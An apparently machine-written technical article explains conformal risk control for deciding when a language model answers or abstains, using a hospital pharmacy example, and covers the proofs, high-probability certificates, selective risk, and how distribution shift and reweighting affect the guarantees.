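# Conformal risk thresholds under distribution shift: recalibration and groupwise calibration fixed in advance

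## How a risk threshold is set from labelled examples

A conformal risk threshold is a cut-off on a score that determines whether an automated system may act alone or must hand the case to someone else. An operator computes the threshold from examples whose outcomes people have already checked, which gives a bound on the expected harm from the next case. The bound holds regardless of the quality of the model or the score. The technique grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s onwards to attach error rates to a model's predictions. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extended conformal prediction from error rates to a much wider class of losses.

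### A system that answers or abstains

Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs a language model that answers staff questions about drugs. Some answers will be wrong, so the pharmacy gives each one a *risk proxy*, or score, from 0 to 1 that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be bad. One way to compute it is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the replies disagree in meaning. The system answers when the score is at or below a *threshold*, λ, and otherwise passes the question to a pharmacist, so a lower threshold is always more cautious.

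The *loss* is the harm counted for one case. Here it is 1 if the system gave a bad answer and 0 otherwise, including when the system withheld a bad answer from the model. The *risk budget*, α, is the highest expected loss the pharmacy will accept, say 0.10. The *calibration set* is n questions that were not used to train the model or tune the score. A pharmacist has marked the model's answer to each question good or bad.

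The pharmacy needs the labels because the uncertainty score is only a heuristic. Lin and Dong (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that confidently wrong answers can get low uncertainty scores, so no cut-off cleanly separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Systems that take actions can use the same gate. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts one in front of an agent that operates a mobile phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry. The phone executes actions that score at or below the threshold. For the rest, another model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting.

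Much of what follows relies on the answered-and-wrong loss being *monotone* in the threshold. Raising the threshold can change the loss on an example from 0 to 1, because the system now gives a wrong answer that it used to withhold, but it can never change the loss from 1 to 0.

### Exchangeability

Exchangeability connects the labelled cases to the next, unlabelled one. A sequence of cases is exchangeable when its joint distribution p(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) is the same in every order. So if we know the n + 1 cases but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last.

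Exchangeability is a weaker condition than "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), which means that each case is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that the converse fails. For example, if 100 checked questions are shuffled and dealt out one at a time, every order is equally likely, but the draws are dependent because the first 99 determine the last. For *CARE*, a system that flags errors in medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) split their documents at random into calibration and test sets. The random split made the two sets exchangeable, even though a few documents probably came from the same patient. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, like the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and *Randomness, exchangeability,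 and conformal prediction* (2025) treats the two assumptions as equivalent for infinite sequences.

De Finetti took exchangeability to express what a person knows, rather than a physical property of the sequence. As *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains, someone who has no information that favours one order over another will judge the cases exchangeable. He did not think that rationality demands this judgement, and *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) places it among his inductive assumptions. His larger thesis, that reasoning about objective chance comes down to such symmetries in belief, is not widely accepted, as Schwarz observes in *De Finetti's Gambit* (2025). Whether or not that thesis is right, labels on old cases cannot by themselves establish that the next case belongs with them. Someone has to judge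 that from what they know about where the cases come from, and a pharmacist who knows that the vendor replaced the model last night has no basis for that judgement.

### The rule and its proof

Fix in advance a finite list of candidate thresholds, for instance 0.00, 0.01, and so on up to 1.00, together with one below every possible score, at which the system answers nothing. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss of case i at threshold λ. Conformal risk control (CRC) takes the largest λ on the list for which

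(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold qualifies, the system answers nothing. The added 1 stands in for the unknown loss on the next case, taken at its worst possible value. For a loss with maximum B, the added term is B instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a parameter that means more caution as it grows, so they look for the smallest value that qualifies. The version here reverses that direction and is essentially the one in CORA.

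The proof compares the pharmacy's threshold, λ̂, with a threshold, λ*, that only someone who already knew the next label could compute.

1. Let λ* be the largest threshold on the list at which the average of all n + 1 losses, the next case's included, is at most α. Such a threshold exists, because answering nothing gives an average of 0.
2. λ̂ is never above λ*. If λ̂ satisfied the rule, the calibration losses plus 1, divided by n + 1, came to at most α. The next loss is at most 1, so the average of all n + 1 losses at λ̂ is at most α as well, and λ̂ meets the condition that defines λ*. If no threshold satisfied the rule, λ̂ is the lowest on the list anyway.
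3. The loss never falls as the threshold rises, so Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ*).
4. λ* depends on the n + 1 cases only as a pile and not on their order. Given the pile, each case is equally likely to be the last. The expected value of Lₙ₊₁(λ*) is therefore the plain average of the n + 1 losses at λ*, which is at most α by the choice of λ*.
5. Averaging over all possible piles gives E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α.

None of these steps depends on the quality of the score. If the score is useless, bad answers appear early in the ranking, so the threshold ends up low and the pharmacy gets fewer answers, but safety is unaffected. Step 3 relies on monotonicity, and only step 4 uses exchangeability.

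### Ninety-nine labelled questions

With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the rule requires (losses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.10, so it allows at most 9 losses. The pharmacy sorts the bad answers by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth. If the tenth score is 0.43, the threshold is 0.42. Suppose that at this threshold the system answers 60 of the 99 questions, 9 of them wrongly.

We can check the guarantee here by counting. The next question causes a loss only if its answer is bad and scores 0.42 or less, which would make it one of the ten lowest-scoring bad answers among all 100. By symmetry, the chance that the next question's answer is one of those ten is at most 10 in 100.

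With 99 examples, the added 1 does not change the number of losses allowed. Nine losses give a raw rate of 9.1%, and a tenth would raise it to 10.1%, above the 10% limit. With 100 examples, ten losses would give a raw rate of exactly 10%, but the added 1 means the rule still allows only nine.

Even with no losses, the correction makes the left-hand side of the rule equal 1/(n + 1). If the risk budget α is below that, no threshold passes and the system always abstains. No other rule can guarantee an expected loss below 1/(n + 1) for every exchangeable sequence unless the system abstains. Suppose n + 1 answers all have the same low score, and n are good and one is bad, in random order. With probability 1/(n + 1) the bad answer comes last, so the calibration set contains only good answers. A rule that lets the next answer with that score through after an all-good calibration set will then incur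 a loss, so its expected loss is at least 1/(n + 1). With 99 labels the lowest usable budget is 1%, and a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 labels.

### What the average leaves open

The CRC guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that the expectation in step 5 is over both the next case and the draw of the calibration set.

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so it does not limit the error rate for any one kind of case. Suppose that 90% of the pharmacy's questions concern adults, and 5% of those are answered wrongly, while 10% concern children, and 50% of those are answered wrongly. The overall rate is 9.5%, which is within the allowed limit. Bedi and colleagues state that CARE's guarantees do not extend to single documents or to subgroups. One response is to set a separate threshold for each group.

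The guarantee also does not apply to any particular calibration set. The threshold λ̂ depends on which 99 questions the pharmacy labelled, and some draws make it too permissive. If the questions are independent, the scores are fine-grained, and the model is wrong well over 10% of the time, the true risk of the threshold in the example roughly follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 90. Its mean is the intended 0.10, but the true risk exceeds 0.10 in about 46% of draws and 0.15 in about 6%.

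More labels narrow the spread in risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that outlines polyps in medical images. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels missed, and the budget was 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean loss on held-out images averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Some of that variation comes from the choice of held-out images, but many splits must have exceeded the budget.

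### High-probability certificates

A pharmacy that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year relies on a single draw of the calibration set, and may well want a guarantee about that draw. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give one in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. Let R(λ) be the true risk at threshold λ, meaning the expected loss on new cases with λ held fixed. If cases are i.i.d., the threshold λ̂ chosen from the calibration set satisfies P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. The probability is over the draw of the calibration set, and the user chooses δ as well as α, often setting δ to 0.05 or 0.10.

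The method computes an upper confidence bound on the true risk at each threshold, and raises the threshold for as long as the bound stays below α. When the loss is monotone, checking many thresholds does not weaken the confidence level. If the true risk at the chosen threshold exceeds α, the search has passed the point where the true risk equals α, so the bound at that one point was too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

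For a loss of 0 or 1, the exact bound comes from the binomial distribution and is often called the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the largest true risk at which the probability of seeing the observed number of losses or fewer is at least δ. With 99 labels, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, it allows 4 losses, where CRC allows 9. Cruder bounds can be too loose to certify any threshold at this sample size. Hoeffding's, the simplest, adds a margin of about 0.12 to the observed rate, which exceeds α even when there are no losses.

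The certificate also needs more labels. Even with no losses in n calibration cases, it certifies a budget α only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

| Risk budget α | Fewest labels for CRC | Fewest labels for a 95% certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2,995 |

As the calibration set grows, the risk under a certificate approaches the budget at a rate of 1/√n, compared with 1/n for CRC. The certificate's rate is slower because it provides confidence in the threshold set from a single calibration draw. That trade-off seems worthwhile where one threshold will govern many decisions, and less so where an organisation calibrates many systems separately and cares about their average risk. Neither guarantee bounds the risk for children's doses in particular.

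### Error among the answers given

So far, the risk has been the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly. Users often care instead about the *selective risk*, which is the share of the system's answers that are wrong. The two can differ widely. In the worked example, the system answered 60 of 99 questions and got 9 wrong, so the risk was 9.1% but the selective risk was 15%.

Selective risk, the error rate among the answers let through, is not monotone in the threshold. Loosening the threshold lets answers through one at a time, in order of score. If the first answer is wrong, the risk is 100%. If the next four are right, it falls to 20%, and if the sixth is wrong, it rises to 33%.

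The selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected value of (answered) × (wrong − α) is at most 0, provided the system answers at all. A wrong answer adds 1 − α to this quantity and a correct one subtracts α, so a more permissive threshold can lower the loss of a given case, and step 3 of the proof fails. For losses that are not monotone, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss under the CRC rule can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an exact i.i.d. example in which a published method exceeds its target risk by taking the largest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration set (*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*).

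A generic repair is to replace each loss with its highest value at any equally or more cautious threshold. This is useless here because it removes the credit for correct answers but keeps the penalties for wrong ones, so no threshold can bring the corrected total down to zero.

The standard solution is a certificate that does not require risk to be monotone in the threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, and keeps the thresholds for which this hypothesis is rejected. For selective risk, the test is an exact binomial test on only the calibration cases that the system would answer. Because the procedure tests many thresholds without assuming monotonicity, it must limit the chance of even one false rejection to δ. It can divide δ by the number of thresholds and test each at that level,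 or test them at level δ in an order fixed beforehand and stop at the first failure to reject. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold kept has a risk of at most α, so the user may pick any of them. The test is strict. If the pharmacy had fixed the threshold at 0.42 in advance and the system answered 60 of the labelled questions, certifying at 95% confidence that at most 10% of answers are wrong would require no more than one wrong answer among the 60.

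Some methods guarantee selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, in expectation, but the guarantees have limitations. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds the expected loss by α plus a slack term, which grows with how far the threshold moves when one case is removed from the data. Wang and colleagues note that a slack of β on that loss becomes β/r on the error rate among answers, where r is the share of questions answered. A slack of 0.01 therefore becomes five percentage points if the system answers one question in five. Their method removes the slack but needs a threshold already known, or separately certified, to be safe. Lin and Dong prove control only in the limit of large calibration sets, though in their tests, with a target of 15%, the average error among accepted answers was 14.3% on one question-answering benchmark and 13.8%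 on another.

### One name for different guarantees

Applied papers sometimes conflate these guarantees. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes "conformal risk control" as choosing a threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound, so that the selective risk is at most α with probability 1 − δ, and credits this to Angelopoulos and co-authors. That guarantee is a certificate, and the CRC theorem does not cover selective risk. The paper's rule also takes the largest of 100 candidate thresholds that passes the bound, without correcting for the 100 tests or stopping at the first failure. Without monotonicity, a bound that is valid at each threshold separately does not justify that choice.

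CORA misstates the denominator in its guarantee. Feng and colleagues calibrate the answered-and-wrong loss, which here is the share of all *proposed* actions that are harmful and executed, and the CRC rule bounds its expectation. But they then write that a budget of 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of *autonomous* actions, which is selective risk. If the phone executed only a tenth of the proposals, a 1% rate among proposals would mean that one in ten executed actions was harmful.

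CARE uses both guarantees and labels them correctly. It uses CRC to bound the expected risk of unsupported sentences in a summary, and Learn then Test to bound the risk of omissions with 95% confidence. A reader can usually tell which guarantee a paper offers by looking for a δ and checking whether the error rate is a share of all cases or only of those on which the system acted.

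## What has to stay the same after calibration

The proof of conformal risk control uses exchangeability in only one step, where it applies to the losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues state their theorem for exchangeable loss functions L₁(λ), …, Lₙ₊₁(λ), so the inputs matter only through the losses they lead to. A pharmacy can therefore lose its guarantee if the losses change while the mix of questions stays the same, and it can keep the guarantee when the questions are quite different if the losses remain exchangeable.

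### From question to loss in four links

Each record in the calibration set comes out of a chain:

1. The *task* supplies an input, here a question about a drug.
2. The *generator* turns the input into an output. The generator is the model together with its prompt template, decoding settings and numerical precision.
3. The *risk proxy* gives the output a score.
4. The *annotation policy* gives it a loss label. The policy consists of the rules that decide whether an output counts as bad, and the people or programs that apply them.

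A case's score and label form its *score-and-loss pair*, which determines the loss at every threshold. The CRC guarantee therefore holds whenever the n + 1 pairs are exchangeable.

Exchangeable inputs give exchangeable pairs if the other three links, generating, scoring and grading, stay fixed. Chen and Li (2026) prove this in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* for a language model that solves mathematics problems and either submits or withholds its answer. The joint probability of all the records is the probability of the problems multiplied by one factor per problem, which covers those three links. When that factor is the same function for every problem, reordering the records leaves the product unchanged. The generator can sample its words at random, because the factor includes the sampling. But the system has to handle each problem separately, so the argument fails if an assistant carries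 notes from one question to the next, even when nobody has updated anything.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a system as a query, a random answer and a rule that accepts or rejects the answer. Its guarantee assumes only that calibration and test items are exchangeable. Comparing queries checks only part of this assumption, because a change in how answers are generated or accepted can also break it.

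In the worked example the threshold was 0.42, and the system answered 60 of the 99 calibration questions, nine of them wrongly. The same 99 questions could give different results if something later in the process changed. A new version of the model might repeat its mistakes more consistently, which would lower the scores of wrong answers, so more of them would pass the threshold. If the team sampled three replies per question instead of ten to save money, the same answers would get different scores. Or the pharmacy might start to count an answer as bad if it omits a warning about kidney function. If six of the 51 correct answers lacked that warning, the losses would rise from 9 in 99 to 15 in 99, or 15.2%, even though the questions, answers and scores had not changed.

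The things that must stay the same after calibration often change together. Chen and Li compute their score from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, so changing the model also changes the score.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of an input X and a target Y changes. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X does not. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues extended conformal prediction to this case by reweighting the old data in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Under *label shift*, the distribution of Y changes but the distribution of X given Y does not. Under *concept shift*, the distribution of Y given X changes.

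These names are defined for two variables, X and Y, but the chain has four. If Y is the good-or-bad label, the right name depends on the choice of X.

| Link that changes | X is the question | X is the question and its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| Generator | Concept shift | Covariate shift |
| Risk proxy | No shift | No shift |
| Annotation policy | Concept shift | Concept shift |

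The textbook definitions of shift fit a change in the risk proxy worst. Questions, answers and labels keep their joint distribution, so nothing has shifted by those definitions, yet a cut-off of 0.42 on the old score may be meaningless on the new one. A change in the annotation policy does meet the definition of concept shift, but the name suggests a change in the world, when the drugs and the answers may be unchanged and only the labelling guide is new.

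The table omits label shift, which requires bad answers to become more or less common while keeping the same mix of questions, wording and scores. This condition usually fails with a weaker model, which makes different mistakes as well as more of them. It also fails with stricter annotators, because they mark as bad the answers that only lenient annotators would pass.

### The price of a change

Let P be the distribution of score-and-loss pairs at calibration and Q their distribution after a change. The *total variation distance*, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Suppose the calibration cases are independent draws from P, the next case is an independent draw from Q, and losses lie between 0 and B.

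1. At a fixed threshold λ, the expected loss is the integral, from t = 0 to t = B, of the probability that the loss exceeds t.
2. At each t, that probability is at most TV(P, Q) higher under Q than under P. Integrating over a range of length B gives R_Q(λ) ≤ R_P(λ) + B · TV(P, Q), where R_P and R_Q are the true risks before and after the change.
3. The threshold λ̂ depends only on the calibration set, so the inequality holds at λ̂ for every calibration set the pharmacy might have drawn. Averaging over those sets, and using E[R_P(λ̂)] ≤ α from the CRC theorem, gives

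E[R_Q(λ̂)] ≤ α + B · TV(P, Q).

For a high-probability certificate, the same inequality implies that the risk after the change is at most α + B · TV(P, Q) with probability at least 1 − δ.

A bad enough change can raise the loss by the full amount the bound allows. If the kidney-warning rule relabels those six answers and no others, the distance is 6/99 and the loss rises by exactly 6/99. The bound adds the distance to the budget, so the same distance matters most when the budget is small. A distance of 0.02 raises a budget of 10% to 12%, but it triples a budget of 1% to 3%.

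Many changes cost less than this, because total variation counts every difference between P and Q, harmful or not. Chen and Li derive a sharper version for the answered-and-wrong loss. Let F(λ) be the probability that a case is bad *and* scores at or below λ. Then

E[R_Q(λ̂)] ≤ α + the largest value of F_Q(λ) − F_P(λ) over all thresholds λ.

This bound is one-sided. It charges for a rise in answered-and-wrong cases and ignores falls, and it pays no attention to where the good answers score. Suppose a new model moves the pharmacy's cases as follows, with the threshold still at 0.42:

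| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, answered | 9% | 11% |
| Good, answered | 51% | 69% |
| Bad, withheld | 15% | 5% |
| Good, withheld | 25% | 15% |

The two increases sum to 0.20, so the total variation distance is at least 0.20 and the first bound allows an expected loss of 30% or more. Answered-and-wrong cases rise by two percentage points. If the rise is no larger at any other threshold, the one-sided bound is 12%.

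Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, make a similar improvement for ordinary conformal prediction. They replace total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. In their example, m calibration scores are fixed at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and the new score is uniform on the same interval. The total variation distance between a fixed point and a continuous distribution is 1, so the older bound permits any error rate. Their bound, with a slightly more cautious cut-off, loses only 3/(2m) of coverage, or 0.15 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases.

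Selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, can rise by more under the same shift. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), one of the few papers to discuss this, observes that existing extensions beyond i.i.d. data cover non-selective losses, and it claims no robustness to shift for its own certificate. A simple bound follows from the inequality in step 2. The quantity (answered) × (wrong − α) has a range of 1, so its expected value rises by at most TV(P, Q). If a threshold had a selective risk within α before the shift, its selective risk afterwards is at most α + TV(P, Q)/r, where r is the share of cases the system now answers. With a distance of 0.05 and one question in five answered, the bound is 25 percentage points above α.

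### Data that drift

So far the change has been a clean break between calibration and use. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop that assumption, along with every other assumption about the joint distribution. Write Z for the whole sequence of n calibration cases followed by the next case, and Zⁱ for the same sequence with case i and the next case swapped. Their bound says that conformal prediction loses at most

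(TV(Z, Z¹) + … + TV(Z, Zⁿ)) / (n + 1)

of its promised coverage, meaning the probability that its prediction set contains the truth.

Considering only swaps of two cases makes this bound much stronger than one based on how nearly exchangeable the data are. In one of their examples, a binary outcome has probability 0.5 + ε at even positions and 0.5 − ε at odd ones. Over a long sequence the alternation is easy to detect, so the data's distribution is as far as possible from every exchangeable distribution. But swapping two cases changes the distribution very little, so coverage falls by at most 4ε.

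When the cases are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between case i and the next case. The factor of two appears because a swap changes two positions. The direct derivation for a clean break avoids this factor.

Barber and colleagues also let the user give each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, so that cases believed to resemble the next one count for more. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, carry this over to monotone losses. In the direction used here, their rule takes the most permissive threshold at which

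(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss then exceeds α by at most B times the weighted sum of the swap distances divided by w₁ + … + wₙ + 1. If the data are exchangeable, the distances are zero and the bound is α, as in the ordinary guarantee.

A test of the rule used synthetic data with up to ten labels per item, a limit of 0.20 on the share of true labels missed, and weights that shrink by 1% with each step into the past. Under two abrupt changes, the average loss was 0.246 for ordinary CRC and 0.196 for the weighted version. Under gradual drift, the average losses were 0.225 and 0.182. Both versions stayed within the limit on i.i.d. data, at 0.191 and 0.181, where the weights made the rule slightly more conservative.

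Shrinking weights also make small budgets unusable. If the weights shrink by 1% per step, they add up to less than 99 however long the record is, so the term for the unknown next loss stays above 1%, and no budget of 1% or less can be met. These weights also adapt slowly to a sudden change. Barber and colleagues show that the coverage lost is at most 0.99ᵏ when k cases have arrived since the change, which is 0.37 after 100 cases and 0.05 after 300. Right after a vendor replaces the model, every calibration case comes from the old system, and fixed weights can only reduce how much those cases count.

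### Three hard cases

Suppose an engineer replaces every score s with s². If the threshold becomes 0.42², about 0.18, the system answers exactly the same questions as before. The distribution of scores changes, perhaps a great deal, but squaring the calibration scores too makes the old and new scores comparable again. Any strictly increasing rescaling is harmless if it is applied to both the scores and the threshold. If the engineer squares the scores but leaves the threshold at 0.42, the system accepts answers with original scores up to about 0.65. Dividing each score by the length of its answer isn't a safe rescaling, because it can change which of two answers ranks as riskier.

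A shift to easier inputs breaks exchangeability but may lower the loss. In the earlier example, the system wrongly answered 5% of adults' questions and 50% of children's, and children's questions were a tenth of the total, so the loss was 9.5%. The loss falls to 5% if the children's ward closes and rises to 14% if its share of the questions doubles to 20%. Both changes move a tenth of the questions from one group to the other, so the total variation distance between the old and new mixes is 0.10 in each case, and we can't tell from it whether the loss rose or fell.

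Easier questions have to produce fewer bad answers below the threshold, not just fewer overall. Suppose 24% of the model's answers were bad at calibration, and the system withheld most of the bad ones. On easier questions, only 15% might be bad, but if the model is confident about all of those, the system lets them all through and the loss rises to 15%.

Finally, inputs can change while the score-and-loss pairs do not. Suppose the hospital starts putting a ward code in front of every question, and the software removes it before the question reaches the model, the score or the pharmacist. No new input matches any old one, so the total variation distance between inputs is 1, but the guarantee still holds. Barber and colleagues give a less artificial example, a linear regression whose inputs form a time series. The inputs can be far from exchangeable while the prediction errors, which are all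 that conformal prediction uses, are very nearly exchangeable.

### A lost proof is not an exceeded budget

When exchangeability fails, the proof no longer bounds the loss by α, though the loss may still be at or below α. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will make coverage too low or too high. Coverage falls below the target if outcomes become noisier over time and rises above it if they become less noisy.

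Their electricity experiment shows that the order of the data alone can affect coverage. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 points in time, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes in the original order and 89.9% after a random shuffle, which makes the data exchangeable.

With language models the misses can be larger, though they don't always occur. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, Kotte (2026) calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, with a target for the error among the outputs let through. The fixed threshold missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers. The models' error on the new data was above the target before any filtering, which makes a miss likely. Chen and Li moved a threshold from one set of mathematics problems to a harder one, with a target of 6.5% wrong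 submissions. Their smaller model had made so few errors on the first set that the threshold let every valid answer through. On the harder set, that gave 9.83% wrong submissions under a short limit on reasoning length and 12.83% under a longer one.

Whether a change makes the risk worse can also depend on which loss is measured. In the table of the pharmacy's cases before and after the new model, the answered-and-wrong rate rises from 9% to 11%, while the error rate among answers falls from 15% to about 14%. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) reports a similar difference for models that stop reasoning early, using one threshold for problems that look solved and another for problems that look unsolvable. When the thresholds were calibrated on problems with short reasoning and tested on problems with long reasoning, the risk tied to the first threshold hardly worsened, while the risk tied to the second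 worsened more.

The measured rate can exceed the budget even when exchangeability holds. Chen and Li calibrated and tested on the same domain in 36 settings, and the measured rate of wrong submissions exceeded the budget in eight of them. Some misses are expected because the guarantee is marginal.

### The distance is unknown

An operator needs the distance between the old and new distributions to evaluate these bounds, but Farinhas and colleagues concede that its true value is typically unknown. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical utility of such corrections in conformal prediction "debatable", since the correction vanishes only if the two distributions grow closer as the calibration set grows. Collecting more labels from the old system does not bring the distributions closer. Barber and colleagues say that if the new cases bear no resemblance to the old, neither their bound nor any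 other method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

The bounds therefore provide only weak ready-made guarantees, and are more useful for identifying what to measure. For a threshold already in use, that is the share of new cases that are both bad and at or below the threshold. Neither scores alone nor overall accuracy can determine this rate. The system might still answer 60% of questions, and 24% of the model's answers, including those withheld, might still be bad, while the bad answers that get through rise from 9% to 15% of all cases. A small random sample can be enough to check the old threshold. If none of 29 newly labelled cases is both answered and wrong, theסample certifies the threshold for a risk budget of 10% at 95% confidence.

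The operator can sometimes measure the loss without new cases. If only the score has changed, the old labels remain valid and the operator can rescore the old answers. If only the annotation policy has changed, annotators can relabel the old answers. The loss also cannot exceed the share of cases the system answers, so a system that now answers 8% of questions is within a 10% budget whatever the labels would be.

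Comparing inputs may not be enough to check a change of task. The distance between old and new inputs caps the distance between old and new pairs, because passing two distributions through the same process cannot move them further apart, a fact that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses to get from data to scores. But when two collections of text are almost disjoint, as the ward codes were, the cap is close to 1 and useless. Fresh labels are the dependable measurement for a new task or a new generator, and an operator with enough of them can compute a new threshold and do without the bound.

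## A change of task, and what reweighting can repair

When only the task changes, the pharmacy's old labels are still correct, but the calibration set contains too many of some kinds of questions and too few of others. The standard statistical repair is to give the underrepresented kinds more weight. This works for some changes of task but not others.

### Mix, difficulty and new kinds

Suppose the pharmacy sorts its questions into easy ones, such as standard adult doses, and hard ones, such as interactions between several drugs. At the current threshold, the system gives a wrong answer to 4% of easy questions and 24% of hard ones. At calibration, 70% of questions were easy, so the loss was 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 24% = 10%, exactly the budget. Then the intensive care unit starts using the system, and only 40% of questions are easy. The loss rises to 0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 24% = 16%, although the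 error rate on each kind of question is unchanged.

The distance between the two mixes is 0.30, so the total variation bound allows a loss of up to 40%. The real increase is six percentage points, which is the distance multiplied by the gap between the two loss rates, 0.30 × 20. The bound is so much looser because it has to cover a system that is never wrong on easy questions and always wrong on hard ones. An operator who knows the loss on each kind can do the exact sum for any mix, and can see that no mix of these two kinds will push the loss above 24%. (Separate thresholds that held each kind to 10% would protect against any mix.)

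Difficulty can also change while the mix stays at 70/30. Suppose the hard questions now involve more drugs at once, and the loss on them rises from 24% to 30%. The total loss rises to 11.8%, but counting easy and hard questions would not reveal the change. A finer classification might reveal it. If the pharmacy had recorded how many drugs each question mentioned, it would see fewer two-drug questions and more five-drug ones, which is again a change of mix. Whether the same event is a change of mix or a change of difficulty therefore depends on how finely the operator divides the cases.

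Finally, new kinds of question can appear. Suppose a tenth of the questions now concern a gene therapy that did not exist at calibration, and the rest keep their old loss of 10%. The old kinds contribute nine percentage points to the total loss and the new kind contributes between zero and ten. The total therefore lies between 9% and 19%, and reweighting the old questions cannot narrow that range.

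### The weighted rule

Let p(x) be the probability of input x at calibration and q(x) its probability now. The *likelihood ratio* w(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how much more common that input has become. In the example it is 40/70, or about 0.57, for an easy question and 60/30 = 2 for a hard one. Tibshirani and colleagues use these ratios as weights in conformal prediction, and the same idea works for a monotone loss between 0 and 1. Take the largest threshold λ on the list for which

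(w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(Xₙ₊₁)) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(Xₙ₊₁)) ≤ α.

The last term in the numerator is the next case's weight times its worst possible loss. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so the operator needs to know the ratios only up to a constant.

Only step 4 of the earlier proof has to change. Suppose someone knows the n + 1 cases but not which came last. The n calibration cases are independent draws from the old distribution and the last case is an independent draw from the new one, so the probability that case i came last is proportional to its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If the distribution of the loss given the input has not changed, that ratio is w(Xᵢ). The expected loss at λ* is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses weighted by w(Xᵢ), and λ* is now defined to keep that average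 at or below α. Tibshirani and colleagues call such data *weighted exchangeable*. The guarantee is exact with the true weights, whereas the fixed weights of Barber and colleagues leave a gap of unknown size.

Suppose the pharmacy has 100 labelled questions, 70 easy and 30 hard, and considers four thresholds besides the one at which the system answers no questions. The entries under each rule give the left-hand side of its condition, which must not exceed 10%.

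| Threshold | Losses on easy | Losses on hard | Ordinary rule | Weighted, next question easy | Weighted, next question hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2 | 7 | 9.9% | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.36 | 2 | 5 | 7.9% | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.31 | 1 | 4 | 5.9% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.27 | 1 | 3 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

The ordinary rule gives a threshold of 0.42, where the loss under the new mix is likely to be far over budget. The weighted rule gives 0.31 if the next question is easy and 0.27 if it is hard, because that question's weight enters the formula. Weighting does not hold the loss on hard questions to 10%, because the guarantee is still an average, now taken over the new mix. The system answered three of the 30 hard questions wrongly at 0.27 and four at 0.31.

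The proof still requires a monotone loss, so it does not cover selective risk. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, study the ordinary rule without assuming monotonicity. They show that if the data are i.i.d. and the most cautious threshold is safe, the expected loss exceeds α by at most a term of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of candidate thresholds. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 labels, the term is 5.6 percentage points. They extend the analysis to shifted data with the same kind of weighting.

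### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes the sample representative at the price of making it smaller. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²).

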